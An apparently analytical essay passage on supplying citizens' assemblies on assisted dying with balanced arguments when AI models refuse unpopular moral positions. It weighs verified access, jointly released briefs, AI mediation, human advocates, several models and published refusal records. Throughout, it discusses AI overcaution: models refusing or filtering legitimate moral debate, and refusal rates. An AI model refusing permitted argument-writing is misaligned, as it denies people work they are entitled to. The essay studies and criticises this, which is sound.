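Verified access would give a company another way to choose which moral views people can examine properly. The company might approve a medical college's assembly on assisted dying and reject one run by a disability group. It might also approve a debate about allowing assisted dying for terminally ill people but reject one about allowing it for any competent adult.

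Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, likens the cyber programme to the checks banks run on customers to learn what normal activity looks like and spot abnormal activity. An unusual bank transfer is some evidence of crime, but an unusual request in moral debate may just come from someone with a minority view, who has the most to gain from good help in arguing for it.

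Defenders of special access can reply that developers already make these choices whenever their models refuse, and that a programme would at least let some people hear more. Both points are true, but a programme could also reduce the pressure on a company to fix a bad general rule, because the institutions most able to complain would be exempt from it.

A better reply is to divide the decision. The developer could check only the procedure, including who runs the assembly and whether members will see every side. A committee that includes people from opposing camps could then choose the positions. An outside body could also do the vetting. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) proposed independent centres to connect technology companies with researchers who study influence operations. It modelled them on US government-funded research centres, where contract rules protect the researchers' independence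 and the companies' sensitive data.

Legislators could take the choice away from companies. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers access to some data. National regulators decide which researchers qualify. But it would be worrying for a regulator to control access for an assembly that was judging the government's own policy.

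Privileged access also raises a problem of fairness to everyone outside the assembly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. An assembly secures equality and deliberation among its members by leaving nearly everyone else out. If the members also had much better arguments than the voters who later judged their recommendations, the two groups might struggle to understand each other. Publishing the briefs would close most of that gap, but voters still couldn't ask the less restricted model follow-up questions.

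Improving the ordinary model avoids both objections. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from internal and external experts, describing harmless uses in detail. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the filter then intervened about 85 percent less often. A developer could ask moral philosophers and disability campaigners to review its rules on assisted dying in the same way, and everyone would benefit without having to apply for access.

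### Briefs released together

Organisers of deliberative polls have long prepared balanced material. In these polls, randomly selected participants answer questions, discuss the subject in small groups and then answer again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of them, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). Before the discussion, participants receive a briefing checked by advisers with rival views, and they later question experts who disagree. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) cites Fishkin's research as evidence that such discussion improves the quality of people's opinions when they have balanced information and time to reflect.

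An assembly could adapt this practice by having a model write all the briefs and releasing none until supporters of each position had approved their own. If the brief for the fourth position were thin, its supporters would probably notice before any member read it. A developer could build a similar rule into a model, so that in this mode it wrote briefs for every side or for none. But if the model refused to write one brief, the assembly would lose all four, including the three that raised no concerns.

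A group that expected to lose could also delay the others by withholding its approval. Organisers can prevent this by setting a deadline, after which the group must accept the model's draft or supply its own.

Equal treatment is harder with more than two positions. Of the four briefs on assisted dying, three argue for changing the law and one for keeping the ban. If each is ten pages long, members read 30 pages in favour of change and ten against. The advisory committee could instead divide the debate into two stages. The first would give equal space to arguments for and against any change, and the second would cover how far a change should go. The committee has a lot of power here, so people on all sides should help choose its members.

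Organisers should be more careful about using a model to report what the assembly thinks. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public deliberations tend to under-represent minority views, and that AI judges had only limited agreement with people about the summaries' quality. Members who hold the minority view should check any summary before it becomes the record.

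### AI as mediator

The best-known trial of AI in deliberation tested a mediator rather than an advocate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, drafts statements that people with different opinions might all accept.

Each member of a small group first writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose one statement. The group members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

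*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. According to Tessler and colleagues, groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.

An example shows why a good mediator can't replace an advocate. Suppose the machine considers three statements for the assembly: "change the law", "keep the ban", and "improve care, and make no change without strict safeguards". It predicts these rankings.

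| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Change the law | Care and safeguards | Keep the ban |
| 40 | Keep the ban | Care and safeguards | Change the law |
| 15 | Care and safeguards | Change the law | Keep the ban |

The statement about care and safeguards beats "change the law" by 55 to 45 and "keep the ban" by 60 to 40, so it wins even though it is the first choice of only 15 people. It may be a sensible place to end a discussion, but it contains no reason for or against assisted dying, and a member who read only that statement would learn little about why the other 85 disagree.

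*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. An assembly could reduce the problem by using the AI only after its members have heard the opposing cases in full.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediators still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Such representatives could help in a large public consultation where most people would otherwise say nothing. In an assembly, they would defeat the purpose, since the members are there to find out whether the arguments change their own minds.

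### Human advocates and existing texts

If a model won't argue for a position, a citizens' assembly can look for a person who will. Ireland's assembly heard from 17 advocacy and representative groups during its work on abortion. Even positions that sound extreme often have sincere defenders. In 2010, more than 100,000 people signed a Dutch citizens' initiative to let people over 70 get help to die if they considered their lives complete.

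When no one volunteers, the legal profession offers a useful model. Under the "cab-rank rule" in England and Wales, barristers must generally accept a case within their competence, whatever they think of the client or the cause. Thomas Erskine defended Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* against a charge of seditious libel in 1792 and lost his post as attorney-general to the Prince of Wales for doing so. The rule protects advocates as well as clients, because taking a case doesn't imply that the barrister agrees with it.

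A developer could adopt a similar rule for its models, but a moral debate differs from a trial. Paine faced punishment by the state, and a moral position doesn't. A court also has a judge, an opponent and rules of evidence. An assembly can partly reproduce these, but a private chat can't. The case for a cab-rank rule is therefore stronger for models that write an assembly's briefs than for models in general use.

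Human advocates vary in skill, and someone who speaks for an unpopular view may face abuse afterwards. Organisers choose the advocates, so they could favour one side by choosing a poor advocate for the other. Equal preparation time and a paid researcher for each advocate would help. So would letting supporters of a position nominate their own speaker.

Books and articles are cheaper, and readers can hold their named authors responsible. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* warns that AI can produce persuasive text "detached from accountable sources", and recommends that people be able to trace what a model writes to particular passages. An assembly could follow this recommendation by having a model shorten a long article and give a page reference for each claim. OpenAI's exception for text that users paste in would allow this even where its model couldn't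 write the argument itself.

Old texts, however, can lack important evidence. An essay from the 1990s can't cover what happened after the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002 or after Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016. A human advocate should add a short update, and members should know who wrote it.

### Several models and a record of refusals

An assembly can also ask models from several developers. Suppose four models each refuse 30 percent of unpopular moral requests. If their refusals were independent, all four would refuse the same request less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). If they all followed the same rule, they would refuse the same 30 percent, and asking more than one wouldn't help. The real figure is probably between these two, since developers share many concerns but their models have differed widely in how often they refuse.

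The secretariat decides which models to use, and no developer has to approve the plan. But a model that will write a brief that others refuse may also invent more facts. If a leading model writes three briefs and a small open-weight model writes the fourth, members will partly be comparing the models. It would be fairer to find one model that will write all four and use the others to check for missing arguments and errors. Staff shouldn't trick a model into complying, because Anthropic forbids customers to bypass its safeguards without authorisation.

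In any case, the secretariat can publish a record of the requests the models refused. Each entry should give the exact request, the model and version, the date, the reply, including any reason given, and what members received instead. Staff should also send the same request for the opposite position, since a refusal is much more informative when the matching request succeeded.

A record like this lets members see where a case may be incomplete and gives outsiders evidence to challenge a developer. It should also include weak replies, with comments from people who hold the view. Propagandists could use the record to find more compliant models, but they can do that with a few requests of their own. A more realistic risk is that members will treat a refusal as a verdict on the position. Publishing the developer's reason next to a response from the position's supporters should make that less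 likely.

### An argument that could hurt its readers

In 1997 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that seriously ill people can have a duty to die if staying alive would place very heavy burdens on their families. An assembly on assisted dying has good reason to consider his argument, because opponents of legalisation often fear that a right to die will come to feel like a duty.

A full-strength version could endanger some of the people reading it. In a 2014 survey in England, about one adult in twenty reported having had suicidal thoughts in the past year. At that rate, an assembly of 100 would include about five such people. Other members may be ill or depend on relatives for care. The protections that make an assembly safer are much weaker for these members. A woman who already feels she is a burden may know that a brief is one-sided and still recognise herself in it, and reading the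 opposing brief may not undo the effect.

This is the best reason for models not to argue the position. The harm would be irreversible, and a model could make it more likely than an article would, because it can apply the argument to one person's illness and family and answer her objections late at night. Studies give some support for caution, since they have found that suicides rise after heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, although they concern reports of deaths and not philosophical arguments. The assembly also has Hardwig's article and other philosophers' published replies.

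There are also serious reasons to allow access. Members are advising on a law that will affect how people die, and they can't judge how much pressure a sense of duty might put on people if they have met only a weak version of the reasoning. Some ill people already hear that reasoning from relatives, or work it out for themselves, with no one to answer it. Hardwig's article also remains available in libraries if a model refuses.

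If a developer refuses an argument because it might harm a reader, the same reason could also apply to many others. The case for extending assisted dying to people with mental illness might harm a depressed reader, and the case for keeping the ban might drive someone in constant pain to despair. A developer that refused all such arguments would leave the assembly with very little to discuss.

A narrower rule would depend on whom the text addresses. A model should never tell a person that she ought to die, whatever reason she gives for asking. There is a weaker case for refusing to write a general essay on whether a duty to die can exist, for people who have agreed to read it. Even so, an assembly that can use Hardwig's article has little to gain from a more persuasive one. Organisers could give members the article and a reply together, warn them beforehand, let anyone skip both, and have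 a counsellor present. If nobody had written the argument down, the assembly would have to weigh a gap in its knowledge against the safety of perhaps five of its members, and a developer could reasonably refuse to help fill that gap.
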